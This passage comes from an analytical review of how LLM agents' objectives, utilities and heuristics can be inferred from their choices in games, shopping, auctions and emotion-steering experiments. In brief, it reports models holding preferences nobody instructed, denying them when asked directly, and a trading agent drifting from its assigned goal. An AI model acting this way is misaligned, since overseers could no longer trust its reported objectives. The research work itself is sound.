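| GPT-5 mini | 9.1% | 23.7% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.0% |

The change is in the direction the instructions imply, but three of the four models protected themselves well under half the time when survival was their only goal. Self-protection is also ambiguous evidence, because a doctor that wants the werewolves to win also has a reason to protect itself, since this leaves the other villagers exposed.

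The players' public statements revealed less. Fauchard and colleagues converted them into embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and found that statements made under different objectives largely overlapped. The models' private reasoning formed separate clusters, but possibly only because the models restated their instructions. In public, seers told to stay alive did reveal their role less often, in 20 per cent of statements rather than 36 per cent. Outcomes were also a poor guide, because players that tried to save themselves did not survive significantly more often. An agent's private actions are therefore better evidence of its objective than what it says or whether it succeeds.

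### Preferences that nobody instructed

Many choices fall outside an agent's instructions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that models bring coherent utilities of their own to such choices. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They repeated each question and reversed the order of the options.

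To the answers they fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three options, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of their outcomes, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

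No developer would have requested some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly, so the objective it reports can differ from the preferences inferred from its choices.

#### Option order

Models sometimes chose the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when a question forces a choice. They average the answers over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 preference. With this averaging, the fitted utilities predict held-out choices considerably better.

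Predicting the averages better does not show whether the model is indifferent. Suppose a model compares the outcomes 60 per cent of the time, choosing the better one with probability 0.9, and otherwise answers "A". It chooses the better outcome 94 per cent of the time when that outcome is A, and 54 per cent of the time when it is B. The average is 74 per cent, but a model with noisier comparisons and no habit of answering "A" could have the same average. Averaging therefore makes a shortcut look like low precision, and removes the information that would most help someone predict the answer to a single question.

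*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies even with the prompt and the order held fixed. The paper tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles: if a model usually prefers x to y and y to z, it should prefer x to z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. Every model violated this condition, and no single ranking with independent noise and the same noise distribution for every outcome could account for the violations. The violations do not by themselves rule out the utility model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance and can therefore break the condition too.

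#### Improving an option

Another test of indifference is to make one option slightly better. An indifferent agent should now choose the improved option, whereas an agent that always picks "A" will not change its choice. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied this idea to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often as it improves.

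Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models met this standard in 25 to 54 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model's size. With reasoning, they met it in 58 to 74 per cent. The largest model did worse than the middle-sized one in both conditions, which conflicts with the earlier finding that coherence rises with scale.

The standard is strict, since a drop from 50 to 48 per cent between two neighbouring versions counts as a failure. But a model that always answers "A" passes, because it chooses every version half the time once both orders are averaged, so the rate never falls. Passing therefore shows coherent preferences only if the choices also respond to the improvements.

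#### Preferences and effort

Even stable preferences between outcomes may not affect the rest of an agent's behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models in the same way, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

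Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The task left room for improvement, because work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done without one. Attaching a harmful outcome to winning lowered the quality of the work.

One possible explanation is that the models did not expect effort to affect their chances of winning, in which case even a strong preference would give them no reason to try harder. Another is that the preferences affect behaviour only when a model explicitly compares outcomes. Painting choices and forced choices involve such a comparison, but writing an essay does not. A modeller should therefore estimate utilities from decisions like those to be predicted, or at least check that the utilities transfer to those decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect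 Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for transfer by comparing economic choice tasks with strategic games.

### Training a model on choices from a utility function

Developers can also try to train a chosen set of preferences into a model. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on US census data. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model, training it further on a narrower set of examples so that it would reproduce the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions not used in training.

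The held-out questions were new pairs from the same pool of 373 outcomes, and each outcome had appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The result therefore shows that the model learned a ranking that applied to new pairs, but not that it could evaluate outcomes it had not seen in training. In open-ended questions, the share of answers that matched the model's own highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30 per cent, so training changed the model's preferences without making it follow them more closely.

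Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) generated their training choices from explicit utility functions. A selfish function counted only the agent's own payoff. A moral function also counted what the agent would receive if everyone acted as it did, an idea that goes back to Kant. In its simplest form, the moral function is

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if everyone did the same

where κ is the weight on the moral term. Fine-tuning on small sets of such choices moved the model's play in economic games towards whichever function had generated them. The effects carried over to two quite different tasks, moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars and price-setting in a competitive market.

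This carry-over shows that the model learned more than a list of moves, but not that it learned the function, because a general habit of acting selfishly or considerately could also spread to new tasks. The function gives more exact predictions. In the public goods game, contributing is worthwhile only if κ exceeds 0.86 when r = 1.1, 0.25 when r = 2.0, and 0.02 when r = 2.9. An agent with κ = 0.5 should therefore contribute at the two higher multipliers and keep its money at the lowest, whereas an agent that has only learned to be generous may contribute at all three.

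### A changed objective or a shortcut

An agent whose objective has changed responds to payoffs and information in new settings, while an agent using a shortcut repeats the same response. Suppose a trading agent should have gone back to reducing emissions but still holds oil shares. It may now be pursuing profit, or it may be repeating its earlier decisions. If the shares start to lose money, a profit-seeking agent will sell them, while one repeating its earlier decisions will keep them.

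The agent may instead still have the right objective but wrongly believe that the profit phase is not over. This agent would also sell the loss-making shares. A clear notice that the phase has ended, sent while the shares are still profitable, tests for this false belief, because the mistaken agent will then sell and the agent that wants profit will not. Changing the payoffs tests for a new objective. The trading experiment varied the instructions, the pressure and the agent's history, but not the profitability of the two groups of stocks, so it could not fully separate these explanations.

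Changes that should make no difference to an agent's choices can also help show which objective it acts on. In the public goods game, cooperative players contributed up to 29 percentage points more in English than in Vietnamese, although the payoffs were identical. A utility function that depends only on payoffs cannot explain that gap. The language may have changed what the players expected of one another. But others' contributions do not change what a player immediately gains or loses by contributing, so different expectations would matter only through their effect on later rounds.

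An agent that responds to payoffs may still be using a shortcut, because a shortcut can use a payoff as its cue. In a group of three, an agent that follows the rule "contribute if the multiplier is above 2" makes the same choices as one that weighs the payoffs with κ = 0.25. In a group of six, each contributor gets back a smaller share of the pool, so an agent with κ = 0.25 should contribute only if the multiplier is above 2.67. At a multiplier of 2.3, the agent that weighs the payoffs will keep its money, while the one that follows the rule will contribute.

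## Heuristics written as choice rules

The heuristic component of a mixed model has to give every available action a probability before the agent chooses. Otherwise, the claim that an agent "took a shortcut" fits any choice after the fact, and no experiment can refute it. A rule such as "contribute if the multiplier is above 2" avoids this problem because it fixes what the agent will do in every game. The table lists the probabilities for seven common rules, where n is the number of actions.

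| Rule | What it uses | Probabilities | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | The agent's own last action | s for that action, (1 − s)/(n − 1) for each other | Payoffs, results, other players |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | The last action and whether it succeeded | Repeats with probability s after a success and 1 − s after a failure | The size of the gain or loss, all earlier rounds |
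| Look one step ahead | Immediate payoffs and one forecast, treated as certain | 1 − e for the action with the best immediate payoff | Later consequences, doubt about the forecast |
| Take-the-best | The most reliable cue on which the options differ | 1 − e for the option that this cue favours | The size of the difference, all remaining cues |
| Accept the default | Which option takes effect if the agent does nothing | d for the default, (1 − d)/(n − 1) for each other | What the options contain |
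| Favour a label or position | An option's name or place | b for the favoured option, (1 − b)/(n − 1) for each other | What the options contain |
| Lapse | Nothing | 1/n for every action | Everything |

The modeller estimates s, d and b from the agent's choices. The error rate e is spread equally over the other actions to allow for exceptions. If the rule gave those actions zero probability, a single exception would refute it.

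Rules that sound different can give the same choice probabilities in most situations. Suppose a purchasing agent orders from one of two suppliers each week, and s = 0.8. If last week's order succeeded, the repetition rule and the win-stay/lose-shift rule both give an 80 per cent chance of using the same supplier again. If it failed, the chance is still 80 per cent under repetition but 20 per cent under win-stay/lose-shift. The two rules can therefore be distinguished only in weeks after a failure, when using the same supplier again is four times as likely under repetition.

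Defaults raise a similar problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell its old shares in the trading experiment fits both the default rule and the repetition rule, because keeping a share is both what happens if the agent does nothing and what it did the previous quarter. The effect of labels is easier to isolate, since an experimenter can change them without changing anything else. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) represents a bias towards rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors as a probability of 0.5 for rock and 0.25 for each of the other moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) renames the three moves so that a model's preference for a familiar word is not mistaken for strategy.

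### Take-the-best on a small example

Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, which is how often a cue has pointed to the better option in past comparisons where the options differed on it. The agent goes down the list, stops at the first cue that separates the options, and chooses accordingly. Here it compares two suppliers:

| Cue | Validity | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed an independent audit | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
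| Delivered the last order on time | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| Ten years in business | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| Recommended by another customer | 0.60 | No | Yes |

The audit does not distinguish between the suppliers, but the last delivery favours A, so the agent chooses A without checking the other two cues. With e = 0.1, it chooses A 90 per cent of the time.

An agent that weighs all the cues may choose B instead. If the cues are independent, punctuality multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the other two cues multiply the odds in favour of B by 0.65/0.35 × 0.6/0.4 = 2.79. B is then the better supplier with probability 0.54. If B loses its recommendation, the weighing agent switches to A, while the take-the-best agent chooses A with or without it.

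Choices based on yes-or-no cues cannot always show whether an agent uses a weighted sum or take-the-best. If each cue's weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller weights, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1, both methods make the same choices. A cue that varies in amount, such as price, gives a better test. An agent that weighs cues will give up a good rating if the price difference is large enough, whereas a take-the-best agent that ranks rating above price will choose the better-rated option however large the difference is.

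### When a simple rule predicts better

Ignoring information sounds like a defect, but it can improve predictions. The reason lies in a standard result from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

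Suppose a new supplier delivers 6 days late on average, with a standard deviation of 4 days, and the buyer has seen two deliveries. The average of those two deliveries has no bias, but its variance is 16/2 = 8. A buyer that ignores the supplier's record and assumes the industry average of 4 days has a bias of 2 days and no variance, so its squared error, leaving out noise, is 4. The two methods have equal error at four deliveries. After sixteen, the error from using the supplier's own average falls to 1, while the error from using the industry average is still 4.

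Choosing between options with a weighted sum requires a weight for every cue, and weights estimated from a few cases vary a great deal between samples. Take-the-best requires only the order of the cues. Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it suits the environment where the agent uses it, so a rule can be rational in one environment and not in another.

A separate argument applies when the agent does not know all the options or outcomes. An agent that cannot list the possible outcomes cannot calculate expected utility. Fu and Sridharan argue that the optimal solution is then ill-defined and that probability estimates may stop being meaningful. A threshold or win-stay rule still yields a decision in such cases, though not necessarily a good one.

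Optimisers have a reply to the argument from scarce data. Parpart and colleagues (2018), whose work Fu and Sridharan discuss, treat heuristics as Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions. On this view, the buyer did better because of a good assumption rather than because of avoiding calculation. Giving the two deliveries one third of the weight and the industry average two thirds lowers the error to 2.7, less than either simpler method gives. But to choose those weights, the buyer must know roughly how much suppliers differ from the average. Fu and Sridharan object that the Bayesian work covers only some basic heuristics in simple domains, and makes strong assumptions about what the agent knows.

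Both sides can accept the main limit on heuristics, which is that a fixed assumption doesn't adjust when conditions change. If the supplier's average delay rises to 10 days, the industry assumption has a squared error of 36, however many deliveries the buyer sees. The average of two recent deliveries still has a squared error of 8.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six language models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) play Rock-Paper-Scissors against one another and against copies of themselves. Each pairing played three matches of 50 rounds. A win normally scored 3 points, a tie 2 and a loss 1, but when rock beat scissors, the winner scored 4 and the loser 0. Under these rules, the strategy that no opponent can exploit is to play paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of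 the time. Both people and models played each move about a third of the time.

The researchers classified each move as a stay (the same move as the player's last one), an upgrade (the move that beats it) or a downgrade (the move that loses to it). The choice depended significantly on the previous result for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. Among these players, people followed various patterns after a loss, while the models mostly downgraded, often more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and o1 did so more than 70 per cent of the time.

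Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a human-like heuristic that the models apply too rigidly. More specifically, downgrading after a loss is what the one-step-ahead rule recommends if the player forecasts that the opponent will repeat its move. For example, a player whose rock has just lost to paper downgrades to scissors, which beats paper. The forecast is reasonable, since people often repeat a winning move. But it does not explain why the two Claude models also tended to downgrade after a win, when staying would beat an opponent that repeats.

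In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed what happens when the forecast is wrong. They matched the models with two bots that each followed its rule 80 per cent of the time after a win or a loss.

| Bot's rule | Result of downgrading after a loss | Models' wins minus bot's | People's wins minus bot's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay after a win, upgrade after a loss | Wins 80% of the time | +4.50 | +2.01 |
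| Downgrade after a win, stay after a loss | Loses 80% of the time | −6.44 | +6.42 |

The same habit helps against the first bot and hurts against the second, which probably explains much of the difference in the models' results. People repeated a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the second bot than against the first, which works because the second bot tends to repeat a move that has just lost. The models hardly changed their play. Differences between individual models are less certain, since each played only three matches against each bot. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, finishing an average of 20 wins behind the second bot.

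More recent models adapt much better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots. Against bots with fixed rules, the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on. The earlier study used games of only 50 rounds, which give a player less time to discover a rule, so game length may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to the choices of people, Gemini and GPT OSS 120B still all included a tendency to repeat the last move.

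An opponent that learns is harder to beat with any fixed rule. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a bot that counts how often a player stays, upgrades and downgrades, predicts the most frequent of the three, and plays the move that beats it. A player who always upgrades changes the environment by following that rule, and will lose every round once upgrading is the most frequent move.

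### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the same six models cooperate more when a game is likely to continue. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10. Some prompts fixed the number of rounds, while others gave a probability δ that the game would continue after each round.

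An agent that looks only one step ahead always defects. An agent that looks further may have a reason to cooperate, for example if its partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Cooperating throughout is then worth 65/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is better only if δ exceeds 0.54.

| Condition | People cooperate | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
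|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| δ = 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% | 100% |
| δ = 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% | 100% |
| δ = 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% | 98.7% |

The first two rows describe the same game, because a game that continues with probability zero lasts one round. People treated them alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated far more when the prompt mentioned continuation. The rule "cooperate if the prompt mentions a possible future" fits its choices better than any calculation based on δ.

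That rule does not describe the models in general. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 hardly ever cooperated in any condition, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 account for about four fifths of average cooperation at δ = 0. None of the six models cooperated noticeably more at δ = 0.75 than at δ = 0.5, although the calculation above gives different results for these two values. However, a calculating agent would also choose the near-constant defection of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 if it expected its partner to defect.

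### Ratings, prices and persuasive lines

Cherep and colleagues built an online shop that can be used to test take-the-best. They used 50 pairs of products in three conditions: ordinary pairs, pairs with equal ratings, and pairs with equal ratings and prices. In ordinary pairs, a higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 30 to 81 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. A lower price had a smaller effect, but for most models this effect grew sharply when the ratings were equal, rising from 30 to 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick. In a comparison group of thirty people, ratings, price and viewing order had small effects that were not statistically significant.

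Cherep and colleagues infer that the models use a hierarchy, with rating first and price second. But an agent that weighs both can produce the same pattern. Suppose a softmax chooser with β = 1 values the better rating at 3 and the lower price at 2. With equal ratings, it chooses the cheaper product 88 per cent of the time and the more expensive one 12 per cent, a price effect of 76 points. With unequal ratings, it chooses the higher-rated product 73 per cent of the time when that product is more expensive and 99 per cent when it is cheaper, an effect of 26 points. The effect is smaller because the rating alone already makes the higher-rated product very likely to be chosen. GPT-5's measured effects were similar, at 75.5 and 24.5 points.

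The size of the differences is more informative, because take-the-best ignores it. In a further experiment, large gaps in price or rating changed most models' choices little more than modest gaps did, which supports the view that the models follow a rule. Their response to user profiles also supports this view. When the prompt described a user who highly values expert recommendations, the models followed the recommendation almost every time and largely disregarded price and rating. Following a stated preference is sensible, but a user who values expert advice would not necessarily pay any price for it.

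#### How much a cue is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the trade-off directly. They showed a model two matched products, one with an extra sentence, and asked it to recommend one. They then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The 113,472 trials covered seven models, most of them from earlier generations, and varied the order of the products and which one had the sentence.

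GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers when prices were equal, but stopped choosing them when they cost about 13 per cent more. A take-the-best agent that ranked popularity above price would have kept choosing them at any premium, and one that ranked price first would have switched at the first price difference it noticed, regardless of the wording. The premium at which GPT-4o switched ranged from under 1 per cent for "A popular choice" to 21 per cent for the strongest claim of popularity, so it seems to weigh these cues against price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but this is weak evidence of a popularity rule, because it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 per cent of the time at a 10 per cent premium.

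Tests with equal products can exaggerate a cue's importance, because even a tiny weight on the cue can decide the choice when everything else is equal. Measuring the cue's worth in price also corrects for this. GPT-4o chose headphones marked "Only a few left in stock" 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the sentence was worth a premium of only 1.6 per cent. The 62-point effect of persuasive lines on GPT-4o in the shop experiment may likewise reflect a small weight, because the products had equal ratings and prices.

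#### Cues that carry information

Following a cue is not a fault if the cue carries information. A rating summarises other buyers' experience, so with no instructions to the contrary, choosing the higher-rated product was a reasonable reading of the task. The models may still have relied on ratings too much. Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality.

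Two of Buecheler's comparisons help separate the effects of information and presentation. GPT-4o would pay 19.8 per cent more for headphones recommended by audio experts, but only 1.9 per cent more for a coffee machine with the same recommendation, where their expertise is irrelevant. It was therefore responding to more than the authoritative tone. But it would also pay 22 per cent more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair that "1 out of 10 buyers returns". Both descriptions state the same fact, so no belief about the products can justify the difference. Llama 3.3 70B was indifferent between the two descriptions, so not all models use this shortcut.

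Sellers of software tools can exploit a similar weakness. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), adding several kinds of praise to a tool's description raised the tool's share of choices by 43 percentage points in one small model and 44 in another. The models gave no extra weight to claims that an agent could check, which is hard to explain if they were treating praise as evidence.

#### Position as a last resort

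Position effects grow when other cues are absent. GPT-4o recommended the first product in 56 per cent of Buecheler's trials overall, and in about 65 per cent when the added sentence had little effect. In the shop, viewing order significantly affected four of the 17 models in ordinary pairs (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout), and 13 when the ratings were equal. Both results are consistent with an agent that relies on position when nothing else separates the options.

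The position an agent favours depends on how the products are displayed. GPT-4o favoured the first of two product cards when it read both in one prompt, but when it opened two pages in turn in the shop, with ratings and prices equal, it favoured the second by 40 points. A modeller therefore has to estimate b separately for each interface. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which shopping agents shown a page of many products picked from the top half 77 per cent of the time. That habit may be sensible on a real site if the site lists the most suitable products first.

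### Auctions and stock orders

Consistent choices can look calculated even when they are far from optimal. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people on two tasks from experimental economics. Each model played 40 sellers, with profiles based on real participants.

In the first task, a seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100 in each of 60 auctions with one, four, seven or ten bidders. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever was greater, and there was no sale if every bid fell below the reserve.

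| Seller | Average reserve | Standard deviation | Profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 32.8 |

The prices do not support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the models converge on rational, profit-maximising behaviour. For the bidders described in the instructions, whose limits average 25, the best reserve is 42. The number of bidders does not change this, because the reserve matters only when all but one of them fall below it, and the seller is then in the same position as with a single bidder. A reserve of 42 would earn about 37.7 per auction on average, and no reserve would earn about 33.2. GPT-4o therefore did no better than a seller who set no reserve.

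GPT-4o's reserve prices resemble a simple rule of asking for almost nothing from a single bidder and a little over 20 from four or more. With one bidder, its average reserve of 2 earns about 1.5, compared with 10.5 for a reserve of 42. The rule secures sales, but GPT-4o was told to aim for profit. People made a different mistake by raising their reserves steadily with the number of bidders, to nearly 40 for ten.

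The second task is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. When demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, the best order is

q* = 300 × (price − cost) / price

For an item that costs $3 and sells for $12, the optimal order, q*, is 225. A common human shortcut is to chase demand by moving each order part of the way towards the previous round's demand. People's orders varied widely from round to round, while the models' orders stayed close to q*.

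The same models thus came near the optimum in the newsvendor task but missed it in the auction, so a mixture weight estimated from the first task would overstate how much they calculate in the second. One possible reason for the difference is that the newsvendor formula is a textbook result that a model can apply directly. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports high overall rationality, especially in larger models, on established questionnaires, tests and games.

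## Affect-like states and their effect on choices

A rule such as "avoid suppliers after a failure" gives the same answer whatever the stakes. Fear can also make a buyer refuse a supplier, but it would work by changing how bad the possible loss seems, how likely it seems, or how carefully the buyer thinks. Models of human choice that combine feeling with deliberation describe these effects mathematically, and researchers can now test for similar effects in language models by directly changing the models' internal activity.

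### Two valuations in one agent

Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2004), in *Animal Spirits*, described a deliberative system that works alongside an affective system, which covers emotions and motivational drives. Their model derives its predictions from factors that change the relative influence of the two. Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, likewise explain behaviour as an interaction between these systems. A particularly simple formula comes from Schneider (2016), in *Dual Process Utility Theory*, who presents it as a generalisation of a 2010 model by Mukherjee:

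V = (1 − θ) × V(affect) + θ × V(deliberation)

V is the overall value of an option, and θ is the weight on deliberation, which Schneider treats as a trait of the person. He derives the weighted sum by assuming that each system has consistent preferences, that the person as a whole ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the person prefers an option whenever both systems do. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that similar assumptions about the members of a society lead to a weighted sum of their utilities, and Schneider applies this result to the two systems inside one person.

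In the supplier example, the deliberative value of accepting is the expected profit, +1. Suppose the affective valuation ignores the probabilities and simply averages the two possible outcomes, which gives (10 − 20)/2 = −5. With a weight of 0.4 on affect, the total is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

At β = 0.5, the chance of accepting falls from 0.62 to 0.33.

Ignoring probabilities altogether is an extreme assumption. The affective system in Schneider's model weighs outcomes by their probabilities, and differs from the deliberative system only in being more averse to risk and less patient. However, he cites experiments in which people's choices reflected more distorted probabilities when the outcomes were emotionally charged. He also cites studies in which people became more averse to risk under time pressure or while holding something else in mind.

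Combining two consistent systems can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose a supplier offers a buyer a rebate of 100 now or 125 in a month. The affective system halves the value of money for each month of delay, the deliberative system does not discount it at all, and each has a weight of one half. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 62.5 + 0.5 × 125 = 93.75, so the buyer takes the 100 now. If both payments are delayed by two months, the smaller one is worth 62.5 and the larger one 70.3, so the buyer prefers to wait, even though each system still ranks the two payments as it did before.

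#### One calculation or two

The same blended value can come from an agent with two valuations or an agent with one. In the supplier example, the gain has a weight of 0.7 in the deliberative valuation and 0.5 in the affective one, so its overall weight is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. An agent with no affective system that gave the gain a 0.62 probability would also value the contract at 0.62 × 10 − 0.38 × 20 = −1.4.

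Rewording the offer can separate these explanations. Suppose the new wording splits the good outcome into "reliable, delivers early" and "reliable, delivers on time", each worth +10, without changing the probability of reliability. The affective average rises from −5 to (10 + 10 − 20)/3 = 0, which raises the total to +0.6 and the chance of accepting to 0.57. An agent that simply believes the probability of reliability is 0.62 has no reason to respond to the new wording.

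In *Dual or unitary system?*, Rustichini (2008) reviewed the neuroscience on whether people make decisions with one system or two. He found evidence for both views and attributed part of the difficulty of deciding between them to the lack of a clear theoretical model of either.

Blending values also differs from the general mixed model, in which one component makes each choice. If the deliberative component makes 60 per cent of the choices and the affective component makes the rest, the buyer accepts with probability 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.40, which is close to the 0.33 from blending. The predictions differ much more when all the payoffs are multiplied by ten. The blended value becomes −14, so the buyer almost never accepts. Under the mixed model, the probability of accepting rises to 0.60 because the deliberative component now nearly always accepts.

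### Four places where affect can enter a choice

Affect can change the utilities, beliefs, precision or mixture weight. Expected emotions, which Rick and Loewenstein (2008) describe in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, belong in the utilities by definition. For example, a share buyer may imagine being disappointed if the price falls. The buyer would feel this disappointment only when the price fell, so it is part of how bad that outcome is. Fear already present at the moment of choice could change any of the four.

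Suppose an alarming email puts the purchasing agent into a fear-like state. Before the email, it always calculated, with β = 0.5 and a belief of 0.7. The table shows the agent's chance of accepting four versions of the contract, depending on what the state changes. In the last row, the heuristic that takes over is to decline every offer.

| What the state changes | Original contract | Trusted audit confirms 0.7 | No possible loss | Loss doubles to 40 |
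|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Utilities: losses count 1.4 times | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Belief: falls to 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Precision: β falls to 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Mixture weight: w falls from 1 to 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The original contract alone does not show whether the agent's utilities, its beliefs or the mixture weight changed. The audit restores the pessimistic agent's acceptance rate if the agent believes the audited figure. Removing the loss restores the acceptance rate of an agent that had become more loss-averse, but has much less effect on an agent whose heuristic is to refuse everything.

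Lower precision instead moves every choice probability towards one half. It therefore makes this agent accept more of the very bad contracts, and it can never make the agent refuse a contract of positive value more than half the time. However, a state that shrank all the agent's utilities in the same proportion would have exactly the same effect.

In these tests, the agent must face several contracts while in the same state. With a language model, researchers can arrange this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token).

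### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of such states is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examines Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers recorded the activations while the model processed each story, and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all emotions:

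v(emotion) = average activation for that emotion − average activation for all emotions

Some of what remained in the vectors was unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text and removed those directions from the vectors.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When researchers raised the painkiller dose that a user reported taking from safe to dangerous, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. The two main dimensions along which the vectors differ also correlate with human ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this match as a check rather than a discovery, since much simpler models of word meaning might show the same structure.

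#### Preferences between activities

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They compared the model's internal scores for the answers "A" and "B", and summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone had a rating of 2465, compared with 1374 for formatting data into tables and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people.

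Elo ratings are softmax utilities in different units. On the usual scale, the probability of preferring one activity to another is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference in rating / 400))

The researchers then measured how strongly each activity's description activated each emotion vector. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

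A correlation like this could arise because attractive activities have cheerful descriptions. The researchers therefore steered the model while it read 32 of the activities and had it read the other 32 without steering. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities start with equal ratings, the model would prefer one of them 77 per cent of the time after a 212-point gain and 15 per cent of the time after a 303-point loss.

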